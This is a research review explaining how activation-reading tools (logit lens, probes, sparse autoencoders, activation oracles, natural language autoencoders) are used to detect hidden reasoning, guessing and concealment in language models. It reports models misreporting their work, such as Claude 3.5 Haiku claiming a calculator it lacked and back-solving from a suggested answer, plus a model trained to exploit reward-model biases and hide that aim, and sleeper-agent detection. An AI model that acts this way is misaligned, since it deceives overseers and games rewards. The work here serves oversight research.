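# Can self-interpretation of activations reveal hidden reasoning, guessing or concealment in language models?

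## What a model computes without writing it down

Between taking in text and producing more text, a language model does a large amount of arithmetic that its users never see. In self-interpretation of activations, researchers record numbers from the middle of that arithmetic and feed them back into the model, or into a trained copy of it, which then describes the original model's internal states in ordinary text. They want to know how the model reached an answer, whether it had any basis for the answer, and whether it withheld anything.

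A description of a model's activations can be fluent and wrong, so judging one takes some knowledge of what activations are. When given the input "The author of The Republic was born in the city of", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a downloadable model from Meta, outputs "Athens". Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) discuss this example in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*. A person would first identify Plato, but his name appears in neither the input nor the output. The model may have represented Plato internally and retrieved his birthplace, or it may have gone straight from The Republic to Athens. The text is the same either way. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) call the unstated middle step the bridge entity.

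### From a sentence to a prediction

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters. The Republic sentence has eleven words and about eleven tokens, since common words usually get one token each. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. It then passes these lists through this model's 32 layers, each of which changes them. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position. With eleven tokens, the sentence produces 352 activations, or about 1.4 million numbers.

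A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds something to it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the rule for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

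Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list of numbers the previous layer passed on, and $h'_\ell$ is that list after attention has added its output. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, what an early layer contributes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

In models of this kind, information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones, so no activation before "Republic" can reflect which book the question is about. If the model takes the two-step route, attention at "Republic" can bring in "author of", and the MLPs, which often retrieve facts, can add numbers that represent Plato. Attention in later layers can carry those numbers to the final "of", where further MLPs can use them to make "Athens" a more likely output. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the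 final position by a large table of numbers called the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and "Athens" scores highest.

All of this happens in one forward pass, and the model writes nothing until the pass ends. To produce a longer text, it appends the new token to the input and runs again. A chain of thought is text the model writes this way before its answer, so each written step becomes input to later passes. An intermediate result can therefore appear in the text or exist only in the activations.

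Language models can now do a fair amount of reasoning in their activations alone. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions with no written reasoning. OpenAI's older GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% and 3.9%.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning may not be faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the mechanisms that produced the answer. A common test plants a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites results from Chen and colleagues showing that reasoning models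 trained with reinforcement learning mention such a hint less than 20% of the time. Models also keep writing out "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer, a habit that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) calls "performative".

A model's explanation of how it added two numbers can differ from the computation it performed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated that the sum was near 92, while another determined that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of this schoolbook method inside the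 model. They suggest that the model learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training text.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model cannot do the task without it. That evidence does not cover tasks the model can do in a forward pass, such as the Republic question.

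### Reasoning, guessing and concealment

Reasoning here means that the model computes an intermediate result and uses it to produce the answer. If a model computes "Plato" but doesn't use it to reach "Athens", then "Plato" was not part of its reasoning.

Guessing means that no such result produced the answer. This definition is broader than the everyday one because it includes answers that are correct and even reliable. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, describe two ways a model can answer a two-step question correctly without the middle step. The first and last items may have appeared together in its training text, as "The Republic" and "Athens" surely do, or the model may give whichever answer is most frequent. Athens, for example, is a reasonable guess for the birthplace of almost any ancient Greek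 author.

Lindsey and colleagues found a purer case when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no trace of a real calculation, though they could not exclude one that their method missed. In a second version, the prompt included a person's suggested final answer, 4. The model's next step was going to be to multiply the cosine by 5, and it wrote 0.8 as the cosine. It had computed the 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer, so the 0.8 cannot be what produced the 4.

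A model can also use both an intermediate step and a direct association to reach the same answer. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues traced one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. For such an answer, it makes sense to ask how much each path contributed.

Concealment means that the model acts on some information or aim and withholds it. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 is false, but it is not concealment, since nothing suggests that the model had its real method available to report. Cases where a model uses a hint without mentioning it are harder to classify, because the model may have left the hint out without deliberately withholding it. Most clear cases come from models that researchers have trained to have a secret. Lindsey and colleagues studied one whose hidden aim was to get high scores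 from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. Its training had also penalised any mention of these biases, and it did not reveal its motives when asked.

### Present, used, believed

Suppose a reader (any system that takes an activation and writes text about it) produces the word "Plato" from an activation in the Republic sentence. One might make three claims based on this output, and each needs different evidence.

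The weakest claim is that the activation contains information about Plato. Reliably recovering that information from activations that were not used to build the reader is enough to support this claim, provided the reader does not infer the information itself. Barez and colleagues describe a standard control for simple classifiers, which is to train the same classifier on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. The risk that the reader infers the answer is greater when it is itself a language model, because it can pick up only the word "Republic" and supply "Plato" from its own knowledge. A failure to find information is even weaker evidence, because the information may be there in a form that the tool cannot extract.

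To show that the model uses the information, one has to change the activation and observe the output. An activation can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and even an accurate reading of the activation won't reveal this. One test removes the information and measures the share of performance lost. Another replaces it with different information. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the Dallas prompt. They suppressed the internal representation of Texas and activated that of California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". The equivalent test for the Republic sentence would replace Plato with Dante and check whether the answer changes to "Florence". A positive result is more informative than a negative one, because a model may hold the same information in several places and perform just as well after losing one of them.

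In practice, models can represent information without using it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested recall and use separately on two-step questions. They found substantial evidence that models recalled the bridge entity, which links the two steps, but only moderate evidence that they then used it.

The claim that the model believes or intends something is the hardest to support. One working definition, which *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes up, credits a model with a belief if it consistently states it when asked directly. This works for ordinary questions but not for concealment, where the model's statements are what is in doubt. Looking inside the model does not immediately settle the question either, because a model can represent a statement without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a belief is a kind of representation that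 is defective if it is false. A model writing a novel or reporting someone else's mistake represents false statements without any such defect.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for counting an internal representation as a belief. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know, coherent across related statements, uniform across subject areas, and used by the model to produce its output. Accuracy or coherence alone is not enough, because many internal structures meet one of these requirements by accident.

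The model with the hidden aim suggests what good evidence of an intention looks like. Lindsey and colleagues found an internal feature for the reward-model biases that was active in all 100 of the short dialogues they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they removed the dialogue formatting. This shows that the model represented the biases during the dialogues. Suppressing that feature and related ones cut the rate at which the model began adding a rhyme about the task to a finished poem, one of the behaviours the biases favour, from about 48% to about 12%, which shows that the model was using them. The evidence for an aim is that this behaviour became more common during training, although the training rewarded other favoured behaviours and not this one. The feature does not explain everything, however. It was active when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, but most of the influence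 on that recommendation came from pathways that did not involve it.

### Older tools for reading activations

Several established tools also read or alter activations, and later experiments use them as a yardstick. None of them writes sentences.

The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had stopped there. This produces a ranking of tokens, in which "Plato" might appear near the top. The method takes very little compute, but middle layers may not store information in the format that the final layer uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the logit lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens fixes this by learning a correction for each layer. The newer Jacobian lens estimates how an activation will influence the tokens the model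 produces later, including those well beyond the next one. All three methods mostly work with single tokens, which makes names and ideas that take several tokens harder to read.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one property. Studies usually score probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Barez and colleagues cite a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues that detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a "sleeper agent", a model with a deliberately planted harmful behaviour, had encountered its trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this partly to the two kinds of activation being so far apart that many different probes would have separated them. A high AUC also doesn't rule out many false alarms when the property is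 rare.

A sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to choose a property in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions, or features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. People or models then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. These labels can be poor. Pepper and colleagues found that a feature that responded to event-handling code was labeled "The assistant should complete a code snippet", a label shared by 51 features.

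Researchers use steering to test whether a model uses information represented in its activations. They add a direction to the activations or subtract one while the model runs, then compare the output with what the model produces without the change. The direction can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

Attribution graphs are the most detailed and most laborious of these tools. Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features and traced which features influenced which others in producing a given token. They labelled and grouped the important features in each graph as they studied it. The Dallas and addition findings both came from such graphs. Since a graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the real model until steering confirms it. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their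 graphs also took the attention patterns as given and did not explain them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later began to explain these patterns.

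## Asking a model to describe an activation

The logit lens returns tokens and a linear probe returns a score. To get a sentence out of an activation, researchers give the activation to a language model. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a chat model's ability to summarise a passage in its prompt, but replaces the passage with an activation.

For the Republic sentence, a researcher would run the target model on "The author of The Republic was born in the city of" and save the activation at one layer and one token, for example layer 15 at "Republic". The researcher would then give the same model a second prompt, such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message", where [X] is a placeholder with no meaning of its own, and replace the placeholder's activation at a chosen layer with the saved one. The remaining layers would run as usual, and the model would write a reply. If the reply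 mentioned Plato, it would count as a reading of the saved activation.

Nothing from the first prompt enters the second run except that one activation. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe the insertion in a general form:

$$\bar h^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f\left(h^{\,\ell}_{i}\right)$$

The right side is the activation from layer $\ell$ and position $i$ of the first run, and the left side is the slot it fills, at layer $\ell^*$ and position $i^*$ of the second run. The function $f$ is any change the researcher makes to the activation before inserting it, and SelfIE makes none. The researcher also chooses the second prompt and the model that processes it, which can differ from the target model. The logit lens is a special case in which $f$ changes nothing and the slot is in the last layer, so the only step left is to multiply by the unembedding matrix.

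### Choosing the layers and the position

For the Republic sentence, the activation has to come from "Republic" or a later token. The layer matters too, because a model builds up its representation of a name gradually. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and read the activation at the last token in successive layers. With activations from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it described a royal title, and at layer 6 Diana herself. In late layers, facts about a name often become harder to extract again. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think this is because the activation there increasingly serves to predict the next token.

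Researchers usually insert the activation at an early layer. If they overwrite the placeholder at layer 20, the activations at that position in the first 19 layers still come from the placeholder, and the tokens of the reply can attend to them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this contaminated some of their longer descriptions. Chen and colleagues inserted activations at layer 3 of Llama-2-70B-Chat, repeated the placeholder five times, and began the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".

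When a model describes an activation, some of its words may follow from what it has already written and not from the activation. If an activation represents Mount Everest, the model may write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, adding "popular tourist attraction" only because it has just written "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore score each token of the reply by its probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it, given the same preceding words. If "tourist" has a probability of 0.30 with the activation and 0.28 without it, its score is 0.02 and the user can ignore it. "Everest" might score 0.9. The scores show which words depend on the activation, but not whether those words describe it correctly.

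These methods did well in early tests. Chen and colleagues gave the model short accounts of events in a text-based game, saved the activation at the last mention of an object, and had the model read from it which of two states the object was in. The readings were right 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared untrained readings with probes on twelve kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or a company's chief executive. The readings were significantly more accurate on six and significantly less accurate on one. On chief executives, they were 48% accurate, compared with 5% for the probe.

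That comparison favours the readings in two ways. A reading counted as correct if inserting the activation at any of the possible layers produced the answer, but a user who does not know the answer cannot tell which layer gives the correct one. The model may also have recalled the fact while interpreting an activation that represents only the company. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of the later computation.

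### Fluent and wrong

A worse problem is that untrained readings depend on the length of the inserted vector. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, asked a model "What does X mean?", replacing X with a sparse autoencoder feature multiplied by some number. Pepper and colleagues credit them with discovering that different vectors need different multipliers and that most vectors work only within a narrow range of multipliers. Outside that range, the model produces a confident description of something else rather than gibberish.

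The description can change greatly with the multiplier. Pepper and colleagues used the event-handling feature with the useless label as an example. With a multiplier of 1, the untrained model described the feature as a small hill or mound of earth, and with 3 it wrote about a formal meeting. Only a multiplier of 2 produced something close, a device that detects and reports an event.

One cause is that a short vector soon becomes a small part of the residual stream's running total, while a long one outweighs what the layers add. Another is that activations from the middle of a model differ from the token embeddings that its first layers normally receive. A user can try several multipliers, but this produces several fluent descriptions, with no way to choose between them without an outside score.

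### Training an adapter and leaving the model alone

Pepper and colleagues dealt with this by learning $f$ from examples. Their simplest adapter is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number that stretches or shrinks the activation and $b$, the bias, is a list of numbers added to it. An activation of $d$ numbers therefore needs $d+1$ trained numbers, or 4,097 for Llama-3.1-8B. The model itself stays frozen, meaning that training changes none of its weights.

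The training examples are vectors that already have descriptions. One set is 45,418 labeled sparse autoencoder features. For another, the researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, saved an activation each time, and subtracted the average activation, which leaves mostly topic-specific information. In training, they inserted $f(h)$ at the placeholder, measured the probability the model assigned to the known description, and adjusted $\alpha$ and $b$ to increase it.

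The table gives results for several adapters on sparse autoencoder features that were not in the training set. The loss measures how improbable the correct label is under the model, so lower is better.

| Adapter | Trained numbers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 |
| $\alpha h$ | 1 | 4.54 |
| $\alpha h + b$ | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| $\alpha h + b$ plus a small matrix term (rank 64) | 528,000 | 1.62 |
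| $Wh + b$, with a full matrix $W$ | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

The best adapter lowers the loss by 3.22, and adding the bias accounts for 2.76 of that, or about 85%. The bias is the same for every activation, so it cannot contain information about any particular one. Instead, it gives the model a default description. When Pepper and colleagues applied the adapter to a vector of zeros, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. When they trained on labels in capitals, the descriptions came out in capitals and were still accurate. Much of the 85% therefore comes from the model learning what kind of answer to give, so the figure should not be read as a share of correct content. The default also has a drawback, because the model may write a plausible label for an activation that contains little information.

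The full matrix did badly because it memorised the features it had trained on, with a loss of 0.64 on those and 1.74 on new ones. On the Wikipedia topics, the same kind of adapter did best. The correct topic was the closest match 82.9% of the time, compared with 0.04% with no adapter, and choosing among six multipliers raised this to 93.7%. More than 90% of the variation among the topic vectors falls within about 200 dimensions, which limits how much a matrix can memorise, whereas the features spread over nearly the whole space.

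The full-matrix adapter's success on one kind of vector did not carry over to another. To score a feature label, Pepper and colleagues had a model write texts that fit the label and counted how many activated the feature. On one set of features, the full-matrix adapter trained on topics scored 22%, worse than the untrained method's 30%, while the simple adapter trained on the same topics scored 39%. The simple adapter is therefore the better choice when the kind of activation isn't known in advance. It also works on ordinary activations, which mix many things together, and they used it to recover the unstated steps of two-hop questions.

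An adapter can do better than the labels it was trained on. On Llama-3.3-70B, the best adapter's labels scored 70%, compared with 50% for the training labels. Paraphrasing the training labels, to give them as many attempts as the adapter had, raised their score to 60%. Pepper and colleagues compare this with fitting a line through noisy points, where the line can be closer to the truth than the points are. But the advantage depends on the test. When the task was to recognise texts in which a feature was active, the best adapter for the 8B model only tied with the original labels.

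Readings also improve with model size, but larger models know more about most topics, and that alone might explain the improvement. As a control, Pepper and colleagues asked four Qwen-2.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, to describe the topics in ordinary text without naming them, as in the party game Taboo. They scored these descriptions the same way as the readings. The Taboo descriptions stopped improving at an intermediate size, while the readings kept improving up to 72 billion parameters and closed part of the gap between the two scores. Untrained readings placed the right topic among the 100 nearest less than 2% of the time at every size. Pepper and colleagues treat the Taboo score as a ceiling, and no reading reached it. The ceiling is approximate because the adapter is free to name the topic.

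### Readers that answer questions

These adapters answer only one question, roughly "what does this mean?" In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a copy of the target model to answer other questions. In one example, they tell the target model to be a pirate and ask it what colour the sky is. They save its activations at layer 15, insert them at layer 0 of the copy, and add the question "How will the assistant speak?" They then train the copy to answer "Like a pirate". They built 16,732 such examples about goals, personas and facts given in the prompt, using OpenAI's o1-preview to write the questions and answers.

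If the copy receives the activations for the instruction during training, it can pick up the word "pirate" from that word's own token without learning to read anything else. Pan and colleagues therefore withheld those activations in some examples and gave the copy only the ones for the question about the sky, which still reflect the instruction because attention has carried it forward.

In one test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct played one of 25 scientists, and the trained reader model had to identify which one using only activations from the user's messages. It was right 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which saw the whole conversation except the hidden instruction, and 77.3 points more often than SelfIE. When the list mixed scientists with politicians and fictional characters, who are easier to tell apart, the lead over GPT-4 shrank to 2.7 points. GPT-4 had to work out the persona from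 the replies, while the activations already contained traces of it, so the lead over GPT-4 reflects the value of having activations more than skill in reading them. The lead over SelfIE is better evidence that training helps.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) set out to make a general-purpose reader of this type. Their activation oracle is also a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt gives the layer the activations came from, followed by one placeholder per activation and then the question. For three activations from layer 18, the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are the placeholders.

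The oracle does not overwrite the placeholders. After its second layer, it adds each activation to what is already there:

$$h' = h + \|h\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h$ is the placeholder's own list of numbers, $v$ is the activation from the target model, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 2)$, then $h$ has length $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ and $v$ has length 2. Dividing $v$ by its length gives $(0, 1)$, and multiplying by 5 gives $(0, 5)$. Adding this to $h$ gives $h' = (3, 9)$.

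If $v$ were $(0, 200)$, the result would be the same. The rule removes the need to find a multiplier for each vector, but it discards the activation's length, so the oracle receives the same input for a strong signal as for a weak one in the same direction. Karvonen and colleagues chose to add the vector because activations grew excessively during training when they tried replacing the placeholder outright.

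They trained on three kinds of data, with activations taken a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model:

- Questions about hidden instructions, taken from LatentQA.
- Yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets, for example whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- Prediction of nearby text. The oracle receives activations for between 1 and 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them.

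The last kind needs no labels, so any text can supply more of it. The oracle was trained on about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues then tested it on tasks unlike those in its training, such as identifying what a model had been fine-tuned to do, or recovering a word that a model had been trained not to reveal. They tested twelve combinations of model and task, and in ten of them, training on all three kinds of data gave the best results.

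The extra freedom does not seem to make an oracle more accurate on simple descriptions. Pepper and colleagues trained small oracles on their own data and got 81.6% on Wikipedia topics, compared with 82.9% for the adapter, and 62.3% on feature labels, compared with 59.2% for the adapter. But an oracle lets users ask about one aspect of an activation that contains many things.

### What later training changed

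Users found that the first oracles often invented details or gave answers too vague to be wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the training questions. LatentQA's questions are about details of a prompt that may not be recoverable from the activations. If an oracle can't find the answer but training rewards it for giving one, it learns to guess.

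Their replacement uses chains of thought written by the target model, Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part, which the oracle has to answer from the activations of the first part. Sonnet is told to pick questions that the oracle couldn't answer from the words of the first part but plausibly could from its activations. This is meant to discourage text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the nearby words from the activations and simply reasons from those.

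Bauer and colleagues measured the effect on a new set of tests, scored so that chance counts as zero. The original recipe scored 0.244, and changing only the questions raised it to 0.310. Changing only the source for the text-prediction task, from web pages to the model's own chains of thought, raised it to 0.274. They had expected a larger gain from the new source, because predicting how the model will continue should require knowing something about the model and not just the text on a page.

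Bauer and colleagues also tested which layer the oracle should read. The original oracle usually reads the layer halfway through the model, which here is layer 18 of 36. Layer 22 was better than layer 18 by 0.025, and reading layers 21 to 25 together was better by about 0.05. Reading more layers makes inputs longer and training slower, so they recommend a single layer about 65% of the way through, which they say gives most of the gain, though the best depth may differ between models.

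Finally, Bauer and colleagues doubled the strength of the injection. In the example above, this adds $(0, 10)$ instead of $(0, 5)$ and gives $(3, 14)$. The overall score hardly changed, but the score for avoiding invented details rose from 79% to 85%. With all the changes together, the oracle scored 0.435 overall. Its vagueness score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large improvement but still a low score. They describe the gains in capability as marginal and warn that the language models they used to judge the answers are noisy. Their oracle still hallucinates frequently.

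### Does a model read itself best?

All these methods use the target model or a copy of it as the reader. This is convenient, and it may also make the explanations more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a "privileged access hypothesis", that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them.

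They trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B and then tested them on its ordinary activations. To score a description, they had another model use it to predict how strongly each token of a text would match the activation, then correlated the predictions with the true values. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 when describing its own activations. Qwen3-8B, which is the same size but from another developer, scored 0.21, and Llama-3.1-70B, which is far more capable, scored only 0.13. Even SelfIE, which involves no training, scored 0.43, but this is an upper bound because it uses the best of five multipliers for each vector.

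Self-reading also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the test, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its own.

In another test, models predicted how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice problem would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted this exactly 83% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B 58%. Before training, Qwen3-8B did so 9% of the time, so any advantage it has in explaining itself does not appear without training.

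Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, do not dispute these figures but argue that they don't show introspection. A model's layers are built to work on its own activations, while any other model must first learn to translate them, so one would expect a model to have an advantage in reading itself. They point out that classifying a text's sentiment also requires a model to use its internal states, and nobody calls that introspection. Introspection in the strong sense would require the model to have a representation about another of its representations. Their experiments examine other supposed evidence of introspection, so they do not test this argument on activation readers.

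Some of the best support for it comes from Li and colleagues' own results. The 70B model needed a projection, a matrix that converts the target's activations to its own format, and this was originally learned from scratch. When Li and colleagues instead began by training the projection to match the two models' activations on the same text, the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.34. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target, scored 0.49, practically the same as the target reading itself. They conclude that the similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one can read the other. If so, using the same model helps mainly because it guarantees the greatest similarity.

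The hint experiment is harder to explain this way, since it does not involve inserting an activation. But a copy of Qwen3-8B can work out what it would answer without the hint and report that. Singh and colleagues make this point about an earlier study in which models predicted their own behaviour. Such a simulation gives a model an advantage over outsiders, but the model is answering the question again, not observing how it reached its first answer.

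In one contrary result, Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B generally described names from Vicuna-7B's activations better than Vicuna-7B did. The two models belong to the same family, and the descriptions were scored by their overlap with Wikipedia. A larger model that recognises a name can write a fuller description from its own knowledge, so this is weak evidence that it read the activation better. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) suggests checking for this problem by giving the reader model the original text without the activations. If it does just as well, the task didn't require information private to the target model.

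The two sides agree that, in practice, the best available reader is a copy of the target model or a close relative, and that a stronger model from another family is a poor substitute unless someone first aligns the two. The dispute matters when a user is tempted to trust a reading more because it is a "self-report", which nothing in these experiments justifies.

### What each choice costs

All of these readers need access to the target's activations, which for most commercial models only the developer has. Untrained reading requires nothing else, but it involves a search over multipliers and can fail without warning. Training an adapter for a 70B model takes about 10 GPU-hours and requires tens of thousands of vectors with descriptions, which must come from a labelled sparse autoencoder or an equivalent source. Training an oracle took Karvonen and colleagues 10 GPU-hours for an 8B model and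 90 for a 70B model. Fine-tuning an oracle adjusts far more parameters than training an adapter, so the oracle has more room to learn plausible answers that do not depend on the activation.

Describing activations one at a time also takes work. An adapter user who wanted ten samples for each of the Republic sentence's 352 activations would have to generate and look through 3,520 descriptions. An oracle can take many activations at once, and for some questions it has to. Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and graded the answers out of 5. The original oracle averaged 1.26 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's when it was asked the same question and given the full text, but it is still low.

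Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking an oracle the same question several times. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 47% of the time. When at least eight out of ten answers agreed, which happened in about a fifth of cases, 94% were right. For yes-or-no questions, they advise comparing the probabilities of the two answers across many examples. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On one test for flattery, this left accuracy at chance (50%), while the probabilities separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.83.

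Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle trained on the fine-tuned model under investigation can do worse than one trained on the original model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word without saying it, and trained a separate oracle on each copy. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word recovered it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same word only 35%. These figures come from copies fine-tuned only on the word game. With copies that refused to discuss the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

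Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect the word inside the failing oracles with a linear probe. They traced the failure to the later stages, where an oracle turns what it has received into an answer. These oracles probably learned to ignore the word because it was present in all the activations they trained on, whatever the question was. An oracle trained on the original model has had no reason to learn this, and the same oracle can be used on every fine-tuned version.

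## Training a description that can rebuild the activation

Adapters and oracles learn from examples in which someone already knows what the activation contains, such as a labelled feature or a hidden instruction, but for most activations nobody knows this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to train a reader without such examples. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer, which writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor, which tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain information about the activation. Slava Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026).

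For the Republic sentence, the verbalizer would receive the activation at "Republic" and might write that the text is about a work by Plato. Training would favour the word "Plato" only if it helped the reconstructor rebuild the original activation more accurately.

### The two models and their score

The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model. Its prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a fixed constant. In the NLAs for open models, this constant is much larger than the length of a normal token embedding, probably because the early layers change a long vector less.

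The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the description inside a short fixed prompt, and a learned matrix and bias convert its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. The conversion is needed because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the reconstructor's activation reflects a prompt containing the description, while the target's reflects the original text.

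Both models train to reduce the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbalizer's description, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many activations and descriptions. To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it to the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

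$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \bar h\|^2\,\right]}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the squared distance from each to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructions are $(0.96, 0.28)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40, which average 0.24. The FVE is $1 - 0.24/0.5 = 0.52$.

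A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and always guessing the average activation gives 0. A verbalizer that wrote the same description for every activation therefore couldn't score above 0. This is an advantage over the loss that Pepper and colleagues used for their adapters, because most of the improvement in that loss came from a default description.

### Warm start and reinforcement learning

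An unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start that trains the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut texts off at random points, save the target's activation at the last token, and have Opus summarize the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

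Opus receives only the text, not the activation, and is prompted to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. Its summaries are therefore guesses about the target's processing. After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement learning follows. For each activation, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one into an activation. The reward for a description is the negative squared error of its reconstruction, so smaller errors get higher rewards. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the higher-reward descriptions in the group. In the same step, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions to reduce its errors. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its warm-started version, which helps keep the text readable.

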